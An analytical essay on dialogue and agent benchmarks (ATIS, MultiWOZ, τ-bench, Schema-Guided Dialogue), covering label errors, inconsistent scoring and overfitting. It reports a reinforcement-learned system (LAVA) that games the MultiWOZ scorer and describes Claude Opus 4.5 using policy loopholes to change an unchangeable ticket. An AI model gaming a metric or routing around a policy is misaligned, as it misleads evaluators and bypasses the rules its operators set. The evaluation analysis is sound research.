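A system that labelled every slot correctly would differ from the answer key in about 65 places and score roughly 97.7, slightly below the record of 97.86. To match the record, a system has to reproduce some of the key's mistakes, which it can learn to do because the training data contain similar ones. Niu and Penn tried to rebuild the record system but couldn't get comparable results.

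The researchers got five earlier neural systems running and tested them on the original queries, then on a repaired version with corrected labels and without the 46 queries that nobody could answer. They also wrote a grammar by hand for comparison, and tested both it and the neural systems on a third version with the names swapped.

| System | Reported F1 | Rerun on the original test | Repaired test | Names swapped |
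|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2013) | 93.98 | 93.56 | 95.83 | 92.30 |
| LSTM network (2014) | 95.08 | 93.86 | 96.47 | 93.29 |
| Encoder-decoder (2016) | 95.66 | 94.75 | 95.77 | 91.85 |
| Encoder-decoder with focus (2017) | 95.79 | 95.02 | 97.61 | 84.31 |
| Self-attentive network (2018) | 96.35 | 94.87 | 96.99 | 93.60 |
| Hand-written grammar | – | 93.00 | 95.82 | 92.92 |

Some of the reported progress disappears when one team runs all the systems. The 2018 network's published score is 2.4 points higher than the 2013 network's, but the gap is only 1.3 points in Niu and Penn's reruns.

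The repairs removed between 19.4% and 52% of each neural system's errors. For four of the five systems, about half of the reduction came from correcting labels and the rest from dropping the unanswerable queries. The exception is the encoder-decoder, the only system that scored higher with the unanswerable queries left in (96.84). Its scores with and without them may have been swapped in the published table. If they were, the repairs did not change the ranking of the five systems.

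The repairs also widened the gap between the oldest network and the best one. The 2017 system made 23% fewer errors than the 2013 system on the original test and 43% fewer on the repaired test. Bad labels had lowered both systems' scores, which hid part of the difference. The evidence so far supports the defenders of the shared task, since the late gains were real in the sense that they remained on the repaired test.

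In the ATIS data, Toronto appears as a place to leave from or fly to, but never as a stopover. A system can therefore raise its ATIS score by learning that Toronto is never a stopover, which is false. Su Zhu and Kai Yu had made a test that replaced each name with one of the same kind that never appeared in that role in ATIS, so that Toronto became a stopover. Niu and Penn adapted this test, and on their version the 2017 system, which had scored the highest of the five on the repaired test, fell from 97.61 to 84.31 and scored the lowest.

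Niu and Penn conclude that recent neural systems in general had overfitted to the names. Their figures support this strongly for the 2017 system but only weakly for the other four, which lost between 3.2 and 3.9 points. The hand-written grammar lost 2.9 points even though it had no statistics about Toronto that could mislead it. Most of the other four systems' losses may therefore have come from something else that made the new queries harder.

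The grammar is perhaps the best evidence that little was left to learn from the test. It has 330 rules, 161 of them specific to ATIS, and its developer didn't see the test queries. On the repaired test it scored 95.82, level with the first neural network. It could fully analyse only about four fifths of the queries, presumably the easier ones, but on those it scored 98.62, higher than any of the five networks scored on the same queries. Since a few hundred rules come close to solving the task, another point on it is weak evidence of how well a system would handle more varied language.

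### MultiWOZ and its incompatible scorers

ATIS researchers agreed on how to calculate F1, but laboratories working on MultiWOZ, a collection of typed conversations between tourists and clerks about Cambridge, used different scoring programs for measures with the same names.

The conversations cover restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, the hospital and the police, and many involve more than one of these. In a typical example, the tourist wants a train that reaches Birmingham New Street by 16:15. The clerk asks which day, and the tourist says Friday, leaving from Cambridge. The clerk finds a train at 13:01 and books three seats. The tourist then asks about Queens' College.

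Researchers use this data for two main tests. In the first, a system tracks what the tourist wants. The usual score is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every value in the system's record matches the answer key. By the time the tourist has mentioned Friday and Cambridge, the record should hold a destination, an arrival time, a day and a departure city. A system with three of the four right scores zero for that turn and for each later turn until it corrects the fourth. If a system gets each value right 97% of the time, independently of the others, a four-value record will be fully correct 89% of the time and a ten-value record 74% of the time.

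Under this rule, one wrong label in the answer key makes the whole turn wrong, and such mistakes were common. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) reports that version 2.1 of the data relabelled the original records and version 2.2 then made further corrections in 17.3% of turns. If the test conversations had the same share of faults, a perfect tracker would have scored about 83% against the version 2.1 labels. Some of the changes only standardised spelling, such as "13:00" for "1pm", but a strict comparison would count those as errors too. Versions 2.3 and 2.4 followed. Scores on different versions can't be compared, and part of any apparent progress from one version to the next may be due to better labels.

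In the second test, the system writes the clerk's replies. The inform rate is the share of conversations in which, for every subject the tourist raised, the last place or train the system offered meets the tourist's requirements. The success rate counts only those conversations in which the system also gave every detail the tourist asked for, such as a phone number or postcode.

Both rates are further from real service than their names suggest. The system writes each reply from what the real tourist and clerk had said up to that point in a recorded conversation, so its reply has no effect on the next turn. The scoring program also checks templates with blanks in place of names and numbers, so it can tell whether a reply has a blank for a phone number, but not whether the system would have filled in the right one.

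Nekvinda and Dušek collected the output of 13 systems and scored it with one program. Seven of the systems handled the whole conversation themselves, including tracking the tourist's requirements.

| System | Inform rate, reported | Inform rate, rescored | Success rate, reported | Success rate, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 95.7 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| AuGPT | 91.4 | 76.6 | 72.9 | 60.5 |
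| DoTS | 86.7 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 68.7 |
| SOLOIST | 85.5 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| MinTL | 80.0 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 65.4 |
| LABES | 78.1 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| DAMD | 76.3 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 47.6 |

All seven inform rates fell, by 3 to 18 points. UBAR's lead over SOLOIST shrank from 10 points to 1, and SOLOIST overtook it on success. With 1,000 test conversations, a rate near 70% can vary by about 3 points either way by chance, so the choice of scoring program often mattered much more than chance.

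The differences came from decisions the developers made about scoring. A system's record of the tourist's requirements might match five restaurants, of which only two are right. For five of the systems, the scoring program checked one of the matching restaurants at random. For four others, it accepted the reply if any of the restaurants was right, and for two, only if all of them were. UBAR's developers used some of the correct answers during scoring, and AuGPT's checked the offered places only at the end of the conversation. Six systems received the correct record of requirements and only had to decide on a reply. Some of these scored higher when rescored, including SFN, whose inform rate rose from the reported 82.7 to 93.4.

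Nekvinda and Dušek also scored the human clerks' own replies, which got 93.7 for inform and 90.9 for success. One system, LAVA, scored higher, with 95.9 and 93.5. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a chosen score. Its replies in the whole test contained 176 different words and 708 different three-word sequences, compared with 1,407 and 25,212 in the clerks' replies. LAVA had learned to mention the right kinds of information at the right moments, which the scoring program counts, without becoming better than a person at helping tourists. The last few points above 93.7 are hard to interpret any other way.

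Systems could also have memorised some of what the test covered. Of the 1,000 test conversations, 174 had goals that also appeared in the data available for developing systems, and every slot value in the test conversations also appeared in the rest of the data. In principle, a system could have memorised the entire database.

Nekvinda and Dušek describe their paper as a call for consistency, not a critique of MultiWOZ. That distinction is fair, because MultiWOZ had the shared data of a common task but no neutral scorer. The evidence against its leaderboard is therefore weak evidence against shared tasks run the way NIST ran them.

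Nekvinda and Dušek published a standard scoring program, but scores from different papers still seem hard to compare. *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a success rate of 81.85 on conversations with several subjects, against 78.51 for UBAR. It gives UBAR 94.17 on single-subject conversations. Both UBAR figures are well above the 70.3 that Nekvinda and Dušek gave it for all conversations together, so the later paper must have used either a more lenient program or a better-trained copy of UBAR. The 3.3-point gain over UBAR is hard to interpret because UBAR's own score can differ by at least that much between papers.

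### How τ-bench scores an agent

τ-bench does away with recorded conversations. Each attempt is a new conversation with a simulated customer, and everyone can run the same scoring program.

The agent receives a policy document with the company's rules on matters such as baggage, changes and refunds. It also receives tools, which are functions that read or change a database. In the airline version, the database holds 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 US cities. The software enforces some of the rules. For example, it rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the other rules on its own. For example, it has to work out how many bags to charge for from the cabin class and the customer's membership tier, and the booking function accepts whatever number the agent enters.

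The agent cannot see the customer's instructions. In one task from the retail version, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The customer is also in debt, sad and very brief.

At the end, a program checks two conditions, and the attempt passes only if both are met. The database must be identical to the one in the answer key, where the only change is the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

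This works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues kept rewriting the instructions and rerunning the tasks until they believed no ambiguity remained. They acknowledge that an agent that passes may not have really succeeded. An agent that processed the return without asking the customer to confirm would break the policy and still pass. The check on messages also doesn't limit how much information an agent can give, as was true of ATIS scoring before the maximal answer was introduced, so an agent could pass it by reciting every amount it might need.

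An airline serving thousands of customers needs an agent that works every time. For this reason the benchmark also reports pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k of the n attempts)

and the published figure is the average over all tasks. For example, with nine successes in ten attempts, there are 9 ways to choose eight successes and 45 ways to choose eight attempts, so the task contributes 20% to pass^8.

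An agent with a true success rate of 90% on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails at the rest has the same average, but its pass^8 is 90%. An average of 90% is compatible with any pass^8 between these two figures, so reporting pass^8 adds information.

In the first results, from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail attempts. Its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. If its chance of passing had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%. It must have been nearly certain to pass some tasks and very unlikely to pass others.

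A high k also magnifies faults in the test. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had people check 100 airline conversations and found that in 13 the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from completing the task. At that rate, a flawless agent would pass 87% of attempts. If such mistakes were equally likely on every task, its pass^8 would be 33%, and a reader might think the agent was unreliable.

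### Faults in the airline tasks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that only returned empty responses. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the retail tasks. In the airline tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow it. The agent passed these tasks because the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

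GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than the agent that did nothing. It would have reached 38% by refusing the impossible requests, so it must have granted some of them or changed something else by mistake. The impossible tasks therefore test a useful skill, and subtracting 38 points from every airline score would be a mistake. But passing one doesn't show that the agent looked up the reservation or understood the rule. ATIS scoring was better in this respect, because a system that declined every query scored 0. Zhu and colleagues found similar faults in most of the ten agent benchmarks they examined, so τ-bench wasn't unusually flawed.

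Other tasks have faults that make good agents lose points. Researchers at Princeton who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents under the same conditions, warn in *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. They offer a cleaned set of the other 26.

The best accuracy in their table for the full set is 58.8%, or about 29 tasks. Those 29 could include every faulty task and only 5 of the 26 sound ones, or all the sound tasks and 3 faulty ones. The actual split is surely somewhere in between, but the total alone doesn't show where.

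The Princeton team also found that one of the agents it had been running came with a file of example conversations to imitate, and that this file contained examples from the test. The team removed the agent's results on December 8, 2025, and announced the reason in *TAU-bench Airline*, an earlier leaderboard. Critics of fixed tests worry about this kind of leak, which would have been much harder to find in a model's training data than in a file anyone could inspect.

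### The loophole that counted as a failure

*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of a new language model, describes a different kind of fault. In one airline task, a distressed customer wants to move a flight by two days but has a basic economy ticket, which nobody can change under the airline's policy. The correct response in the answer key is to refuse. But the policy also lets any passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in a higher cabin change flights, so Opus 4.5 planned to upgrade the customer first and then move the flight. The program compared the database with the key and scored this as a failure.

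Anthropic's announcement presents this behaviour as an insightful and legitimate solution. Its system card, a longer technical report on the same model, instead treats the upgrade as one of two loopholes and describes the result as an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent". When the company's researchers rewrote the policy to rule out any route to a change, the model stopped looking for one.

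Either judgement is defensible, and an airline might well be pleased to sell the upgrade, but the program's key allows only one outcome. In the second loophole, the model cancelled a basic economy ticket and booked a new one, and the program also scored this as a failure. Yet in the example that Yao and colleagues used to introduce the benchmark, the agent is supposed to propose the same move. The difference may depend on which tickets the policy allows an agent to cancel.

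Anthropic's researchers corrected the airline tasks, sent their changes to the benchmark's makers and reported both sets of scores.

| τ²-bench section | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 63.0% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
| Airline, corrected | 77.9% | 77.4% | 87.8% |
| Retail | 86.8% | 86.2% | 88.9% |
| Telecom | 71.5% | 98.0% | 98.2% |

Opus 4.5 is 10 points ahead of Sonnet 4.5 on the corrected tasks but no better on the original ones, where progress could seem to have stopped at 70%. According to the closed-problem argument, faults in a test will produce false gains. Here the faults seem to have hidden a real gain, since Opus 4.5 lost points for finding solutions the test designers hadn't thought of.

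Anthropic's corrections call for caution because it sells the model that gained most from them and also added instructions to the agent's prompt to avoid known failures. However, it advised against using the airline section to compare models at all, which suggests that it was not only looking for a flattering score.

### What fifty tasks can show

Even a perfect answer key would leave the airline section with a basic problem, which is its size. The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a pass rate of 70% on 50 tasks, this is

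√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) = 0.065

or 6.5 points. The 95% margin is nearly twice that, about 13 points in each direction. Two agents that both score near 70% would have to differ by about 18 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, if each had faced its own sample of tasks.

It helps that the agents face the same tasks, because the uncertainty in the gap then depends on how many tasks one agent passes and the other fails. If there are ten such tasks out of 50, the standard error of the difference is √10 ÷ 50, or 6.3 points, so a gap must still be about 12 points to be statistically significant. By this measure, the 10-point lead of Opus 4.5 on the corrected tasks is suggestive at best.

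Running each task several times, as Anthropic did, makes the average on these 50 tasks more precise but doesn't make the tasks more representative of what airline customers ask for. Differences of a point or two still mean little. On the Princeton team's earlier leaderboard, the top two agents scored 56% and the next two 54%, a difference of one task on a single run each.

Newer tests use more tasks. ThinkingBox-Bench (2026) has 507 across five kinds of business, and Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each task. At a pass rate of 70%, the larger number of tasks reduces the margin of error from 13 points to 4.

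### Telecom and the speed of saturation

The telecom section of τ²-bench is better made. Its tasks are about repairing a customer's phone service, and the simulated customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode. The agent can't press the switch itself, so it has to talk the customer through it.

Barres, Dong and colleagues generated these tasks with a program that combines small parts. Each part has a step that causes a problem (turn airplane mode on), a step that fixes it (turn it off) and a test of whether the phone now works. The program produced 2,285 tasks, from which the team chose 114. It also confirmed that the steps listed for each task solve it and that the task stays unsolved until the last step, which should stop an agent from passing by doing nothing. Annotators found that the simulated customer made fatal mistakes in 6% of telecom conversations, about half the rate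 in the airline section.

When the benchmark came out in June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Part of the difficulty was the conversation with the customer. When the agent could operate the customer's phone directly, GPT-4.1's pass rate rose by 18 points and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, by 25.

Five months later, Opus 4.5 scored 98.2%. The gap between it and Sonnet 4.5 is less than one task in 114, so the section could no longer distinguish Anthropic's two newest models. It was saturated in the ordinary sense, with scores close to 100%. The original airline section had reached a similar point at about 70%, seemingly because its faults held scores down.

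Most of the telecom gain is probably real. Anthropic changed the prompts for the agent and the customer, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the June figures. But Anthropic also tested Opus 4.1 under the same conditions and got 71.5%, and the 27-point gap between the two models is about six standard errors. Mistakes in the answer key can't explain much of a rise that ends at 98%. Contamination is harder to rule out, because the tasks had been public since June and could have entered the training data.

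### Later versions, and scores in 2026

Sierra, which made τ-bench and sells customer-service agents, has kept extending the test. On March 18, 2026, it released τ³-bench, which corrects many of the old airline, retail and telecom tasks. Some of the corrections came from Anthropic and many from an audit by Amazon.

The new version also adds harder material. In a banking section, the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents before it can act. Sierra reported at the release that the best model passed about 25% of these tasks, and only 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Another addition replaces typing with speech. Text agents that reason before answering passed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents passed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. The voice agents often failed at the start, because an agent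 that mishears one letter of a name or an email address can't find the customer's account. A missing city name had similarly stopped callers to BBN's Communicator system.

By September 2026, Sierra regarded the original question of whether models could be reliable agents as settled. In *Hyper-τ-bench*, which tests whether models can build customer-service agents, it describes being a reliable agent as "table stakes now". That is a strong claim given Sierra's own banking and voice results from six months earlier, though models had improved since then.

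The older airline scores remained hard to interpret. LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Airline*, an undated tracker of published results on the original 50 tasks, lists 23 models with an average score of 49.5%, and the best is still Sonnet 4.5 at 70.0%. The Princeton team has stopped adding new models to its earlier leaderboard to work on measuring reliability. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* ranked Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5 first on October 29, 2026, with 79.9%. Anthropic had reported a higher score, 87.8%, for Opus 4.5 on its corrected tasks a year earlier, but the two figures come from different set-ups, so they don't show that the newer model is worse.

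OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models hosted by various companies, uses the test to decide which host to send requests to, not to find the best model. The same model can behave differently depending on who hosts it, for example if one host's software garbles the function calls. Capable models do reasonably well on the airline tasks, so an unexpectedly low score suggests a problem with the host.

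## Whether skill at one booking task carries over to others

Correcting a benchmark's answer key makes its scores a better measure of booking skill. The scores would also indicate broader conversational skill if, as Allen's group at Rochester hypothesized, most of the difficulty of practical dialogue is the same whatever the task. If so, a system that can sell flights should need little more to arrange a medical appointment. Researchers have often moved systems from one task to another, and the results depend on how different the tasks are and how the system acquired its skill.

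### What hand-built systems reused

Allen and colleagues reused much of their TRIPS system for each new task, keeping its grammar and a general model of meaning for the common core of conversational English. Developers then wrote "scenario" files containing the new task's words and categories, and rules for translating general meanings into the task's terms.

In the group's emergency system, for example, a user says, "We need to get the woman in Penfield to Strong." The general part interprets this as a need to move someone to a place. Only the task-specific part supplies the facts that Penfield is a town, that Strong is a hospital, and that taking an injured woman there is a sensible goal. A travel-booking system would presumably use the same general part to interpret "I need to get to Denver."

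The aim was a shell that other developers could adapt without the group's help. Galescu, Teng and colleagues, including Allen, concede in *Cogent* (2018) that this goal "has so far remained elusive". In each earlier version of TRIPS, the part that managed the conversation was too closely tied to the part that solved the task's problems, and the same team had built every version.

Cogent's shell interprets what the user says and records which goals both sides have agreed to pursue. A separate program, which developers write for each task, decides whether a goal is possible. If a user asks for a tower of five blue blocks when there are only four, the task program rejects the goal, gives a reason from a fixed list (insufficient resources) and can suggest a tower of four instead. The shell doesn't need any information about blocks to handle this exchange. The same kind of exchange would work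 for a caller who wants British Airways on a route that only United flies, and it would provide the explanation missing from the Communicator calls that Wallis studied.

Developers have built six systems on the shell, five of them outside the Cogent team. Their subjects include molecular biology, composing music and animated stories. All six use the same grammar. Two needed extra concepts and tools for recognising names, which the Cogent team supplied. Every system needed its own task program and reply templates.

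This is better evidence than the Rochester group's account of its own grammar, because other people did most of the adapting. But Galescu and colleagues don't give success rates or say how the work was divided between shared and new parts, and none of the six systems handles bookings. The biology assistant's task program coordinates several specialist programs, which must have taken a lot of effort. This doesn't count against the hypothesis, which covers only interpreting language and managing dialogue, but it does mean that a system that is good at one task can still be far from ready for another.

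### A parser moved from ATIS to Communicator

Transfer is easier to measure in systems that learn from data, because researchers can compare a system trained on an old task with one trained on the new task from the start. He and Young (2005), in *Spoken Language Understanding using the Hidden Vector State Model*, did this with a parser, a program that extracts the slots from a sentence. They trained it on 4,978 ATIS queries, then tested it on Communicator callers' utterances about flights and on requests for tourist information.

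| F1 on the new task | Trained on ATIS alone | Trained on the new task alone | Trained on ATIS plus sentences from the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicator flights | 83.3 | 89.5 | 89.2 (50 sentences) |
| Tourist information | 41.3 | 73.3 | 70.6 (about 1,600 sentences) |

The ATIS parser was 6.2 points worse than a parser trained on 10,682 Communicator sentences. Adding 50 Communicator sentences recovered 5.9 of those points. But the subject was still flights, and Communicator used all 85 of the ATIS labels plus 14 more. The main difference was in how people spoke.

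Only 14 of the 80 tourist-information labels occur in ATIS. A parser can't assign a label that was missing from its training data, so training on flight queries didn't help it recognise the names of bars or films. He and Young also paired labels that occurred in similar contexts, so that the parser could learn about both from the same examples. Treating airports and restaurants alike raised F1 by 1.5 points, but every other pairing lowered it slightly. They call this a very preliminary test, and with only 157 test sentences the one gain could easily be due to chance.

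Price had predicted that much of the work on air travel would carry over to other subjects. The prediction held up well as a claim about labour between ATIS and Communicator, since 50 sentences were nearly as useful as 10,000, but it was much less true of tourist information. The ATIS score was a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The parser scored 90 to 92 on ATIS with accurate transcripts, but that score did not predict the 41.3. The experiment covered only the understanding of single sentences, so it can't show whether skill at managing a conversation carries over.

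### Services missing from the training data

Later researchers often didn't test whether skill at one task carried over to others. Larson and Leach catalogued 40 datasets for recognising users' requests and the details in them, but found that academic researchers often tested their models on only a few. Moving a system to a new service was also expensive. According to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a system trained on data such as MultiWOZ typically needed newly labelled examples before it could work with another airline or restaurant service.

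Google's Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, introduced in *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*, was meant to remove that expense. Each service comes with a schema that lists its slots and functions and describes each in ordinary English. The system reads the schema as well as the conversation, so in principle it can work with a service that didn't exist when its developers trained it. One flight service, for example, has a slot for the number of stops, while another has a yes-or-no slot for direct flights only, and the system has to fill whichever slot the schema lists.

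*Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking Task at DSTC8* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2020) describes a challenge in which 25 teams built trackers for this data. The training set had over 16,000 conversations about 26 services, and 77% of the test turns involved at least one service that was not in the training set. The main score was joint goal accuracy, the strict measure also used for MultiWOZ.

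| Tracker | Services in the training data | New services |
|---|---|---|
| Team 9 (the winner) | 92.4% | 84.6% |
| Team 10 | 92.0% | 61.9% |
| Team 2 | 73.6% | 24.1% |
| Team 16 | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| Google's baseline | 41.3% | 20.0% |

The trackers from Teams 9 and 10 scored almost the same on familiar services but differed by 23 points on new ones, so scores on familiar services alone would have made them look equally good.

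The results are more favourable across all 25 teams. The rank correlation between scores on familiar and new services is about 0.80 (1 would mean an identical order), so trackers that did well on familiar services usually did well on new ones too. However, scores fell by a median of 23 points on the new services. Some of that drop may be because the new services were harder, but nobody trained a tracker on them for comparison, as He and Young had done with Communicator.

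Of the nine teams that described their methods, only Team 2 didn't start from a language model trained on large amounts of general text. Its score dropped nearly 50 points on new services. One system is weak evidence, but the result suggests that much of the skill that carried over came from general text rather than booking conversations.

Accuracy also varies widely among the new services, which an average doesn't show. *Candidate Attended Dialogue State Tracking Using BERT* (2026) gives results by service for a tracker built on BERT, an early language model. The tracker's joint accuracy was 86% on a new hotel service but 32% on a new flight service, even though the training data included other flight services.

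The test is less demanding than it looks. *PyTOD* (2025) counts 90 different sequences of tasks in it, 85.6% of which involve a schema that was not in the training data. But *SGD-X* (Lee, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that many of the new schemas closely resembled the training schemas. In the new schemas, 65% of slot names and 71% of task names exactly matched names in the training schemas. The descriptions also followed a uniform style, and every description of a yes-or-no slot began with "Boolean flag" or "Whether".

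Lee and colleagues asked more than 400 people to rewrite the names and descriptions, and made five reworded versions of every schema. "FindHomeByArea", for instance, could become "SearchByLocation". They ran two leading trackers on the same conversations with the reworded schemas. Joint accuracy fell from 72.6% to 64.0% for one and from 60.5% to 49.9% for the other. The weaker tracker's accuracy fell most on services it had trained on, from 80.1% to 60.7%, apparently because it had learned the wording of those schemas as well as their meaning.

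Researchers soon reduced this weakness. Lee and colleagues recovered 4 to 7 points by translating the training schemas into other languages and back, which gave the trackers more varied wording to learn from. The larger version of the model in *Span-Selective Linear Attention Transformers for Effective and Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) lost only about 2.5 points on the reworded schemas, and the smaller version lost 4.1.

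### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar requests

A tracker can also fail when the task stays the same but customers ask for slightly different things. *CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) tested this on MultiWOZ. When tourists in that data say how many people a restaurant booking is for, they often give the day or time in the same message, but they mention the type of food only about 2% of the time. Ordinary requests such as "I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 8 people" are therefore rare in the data. The MultiWOZ test set also mostly reuses place names from the training data.

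Li and colleagues wrote a program that drops, adds or changes some of the requirements in a tourist's turn from a recorded conversation. A language model then writes a new message to match the altered requirements, and two filters reject messages that leave out a requirement or add an extra one. The researchers tested three trackers on the altered conversations.

Rewording the original messages without changing their content lowered the trackers' scores by at most 2 points. When the messages contained new values and rare combinations of slots, the score of the strongest tracker, TripPy, fell from 61.3% to 35.5%, and that of another tracker, TRADE, fell from 49.4% to 18.6%. Of TRADE's remaining 18.6 points, 13.8 came from turns in which the tourist had given no new information.

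Human judges found that 96% of the altered messages with rare combinations expressed the intended requirements exactly, compared with 85% of the original messages. They found the altered ones slightly less natural (82% against 87%).

These losses resemble what happened on ATIS when researchers swapped city names, and they show that a score may not carry over even to other conversations about the same restaurants. Like the problem with reworded schemas, this one was fairly easy to fix. After Li and colleagues added altered conversations to the training data, TripPy's score rose from 35.5% to 56.2% on the altered test and by 1.3 points on the original one. The tracker could learn the missing skill, but the original test had given its developers no reason to look for it.

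### General language models on booking tasks

All these results are now history, because developers no longer need to train a separate system on each booking task. An agent built on a general language model reads a description of its tools and the company's policy, much as Google's trackers read a schema. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* connects the two approaches. (The Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting language models to tools.)

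General ability did not immediately make models good at booking. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported tests of 14 models on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, each run with the same general-purpose agent software. DeepSeek R1 passed 10% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4 passed 44%. GPT-5 passed 30%, fewer than the 38% that Zhu and colleagues' agent passed by doing nothing.

The agent software probably explains part of this. GPT-4.1 passed 16% of the tasks in these tests, compared with 56% on τ²-bench's version of the airline tasks, where it used an agent designed for the benchmark. The task sets aren't identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap. A booking test score therefore reflects both the model and its software, and may change when either does.

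In Anthropic's τ²-bench results from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the older Opus 4.1 by 27 points on telecom tasks, but the two were within a point of each other on retail and on the corrected airline tasks. If most of the difficulty were common to all three kinds of customer service, a gain that large should have appeared in the other two as well. The airline scores had room to rise, since both models failed more than a fifth of the corrected tasks. The telecom gain may have come from something specific to those tasks, such as guiding customers through steps on their own phones.

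Problems with τ-bench make such comparisons less certain. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports that the English original still contains unsolvable tasks and that its way of combining scores overrates some models. It also criticises earlier versions in five other languages for relying on machine translation, which made the conversations unnatural. If an agent does worse on one of those versions, it is hard to tell whether the agent or the translation is the cause.

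*APTBench* (2025) compares base models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming with the finished models' scores as agents on τ²-bench's retail and airline sections. Base models have not yet had the training that teaches them to follow instructions and use tools. The correlations between the two sets of scores were weak and often negative.

The same general tests poorly predicted which models would do well as coding agents. Questions built from the planning and actions of agents were much better predictors. This suggests that much of an agent's skill depends on abilities these tests don't measure, or on later training. But the comparison covers so few models that a weak or negative correlation can easily arise by chance.

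In *τ^τ-Bench*, the research behind Sierra's Hyper-τ-bench, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task close to customer service. Each model had to build a customer-service agent for a business, given the company's records, existing software, a limit on running costs and a client with requirements. It had to ask the client for those requirements, just as a booking agent has to ask a traveller for a date. Yet the models barely communicated with the client, searched the records superficially and tended to deliver the first design that ran. Models that can get missing details from a customer evidently don't always get them from a client, at least when nothing in the task prompts them to.

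### General progress or training on similar tasks

By late 2026 general models did well on many of the older booking tasks. This may be a by-product of general progress, or laboratories may now train their models on tasks like those in τ-bench.

If the models' skill at booking was a by-product of other training, Price was right that booking has much in common with other tasks. But she expected methods developed for air travel to help with other tasks, and here the skill would have carried over from other tasks to air travel. If laboratories trained the models for it, a high score mainly shows that those laboratories have worked on customer service.

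*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers the same two possibilities for benchmarks in general and argues that scores would look much the same under either. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all.

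Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI found that a single component accounts for about half the variance in its data, with a positive weight on every benchmark it lists. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, a modest difference. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

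Part of this agreement is due to differences in when the models were released. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, and Krakauer's data run from 2019 to 2025. Suppose three models from 2023 score 20, 25 and 30 on a booking test and 30, 25 and 20 on a mathematics test. Suppose also that three models from 2025 score 70, 75 and 80 on booking and 80, 75 and 70 on mathematics. Within each year, models that score higher on booking score lower on mathematics, yet the rank correlation across all six models is +0.54.

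The correlations also provide little direct evidence about dialogue, because the 12 benchmarks that account for most of the weight in Epoch AI's main component do not test customer service.

Epoch AI sees two signs of the contingent world. The weaker is a smaller second component, of borderline statistical significance, on which models score high if they are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Anthropic's Claude models, which fits the company's emphasis on coding agents. The stronger sign is that developers spend heavily on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. Epoch AI doesn't say whether these industries include airlines or shops. It also notes that such training might generalise very well, which would make the spending compatible with either world.

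Specialised training would explain the uneven gains on τ²-bench somewhat better than general improvement alone. The same is true of the low scores on Sierra's banking tasks, which combined a familiar customer-service format with new rules. But the banking tasks may simply be harder, and neither result is decisive.

Evidence of broad improvement comes from outside dialogue testing. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

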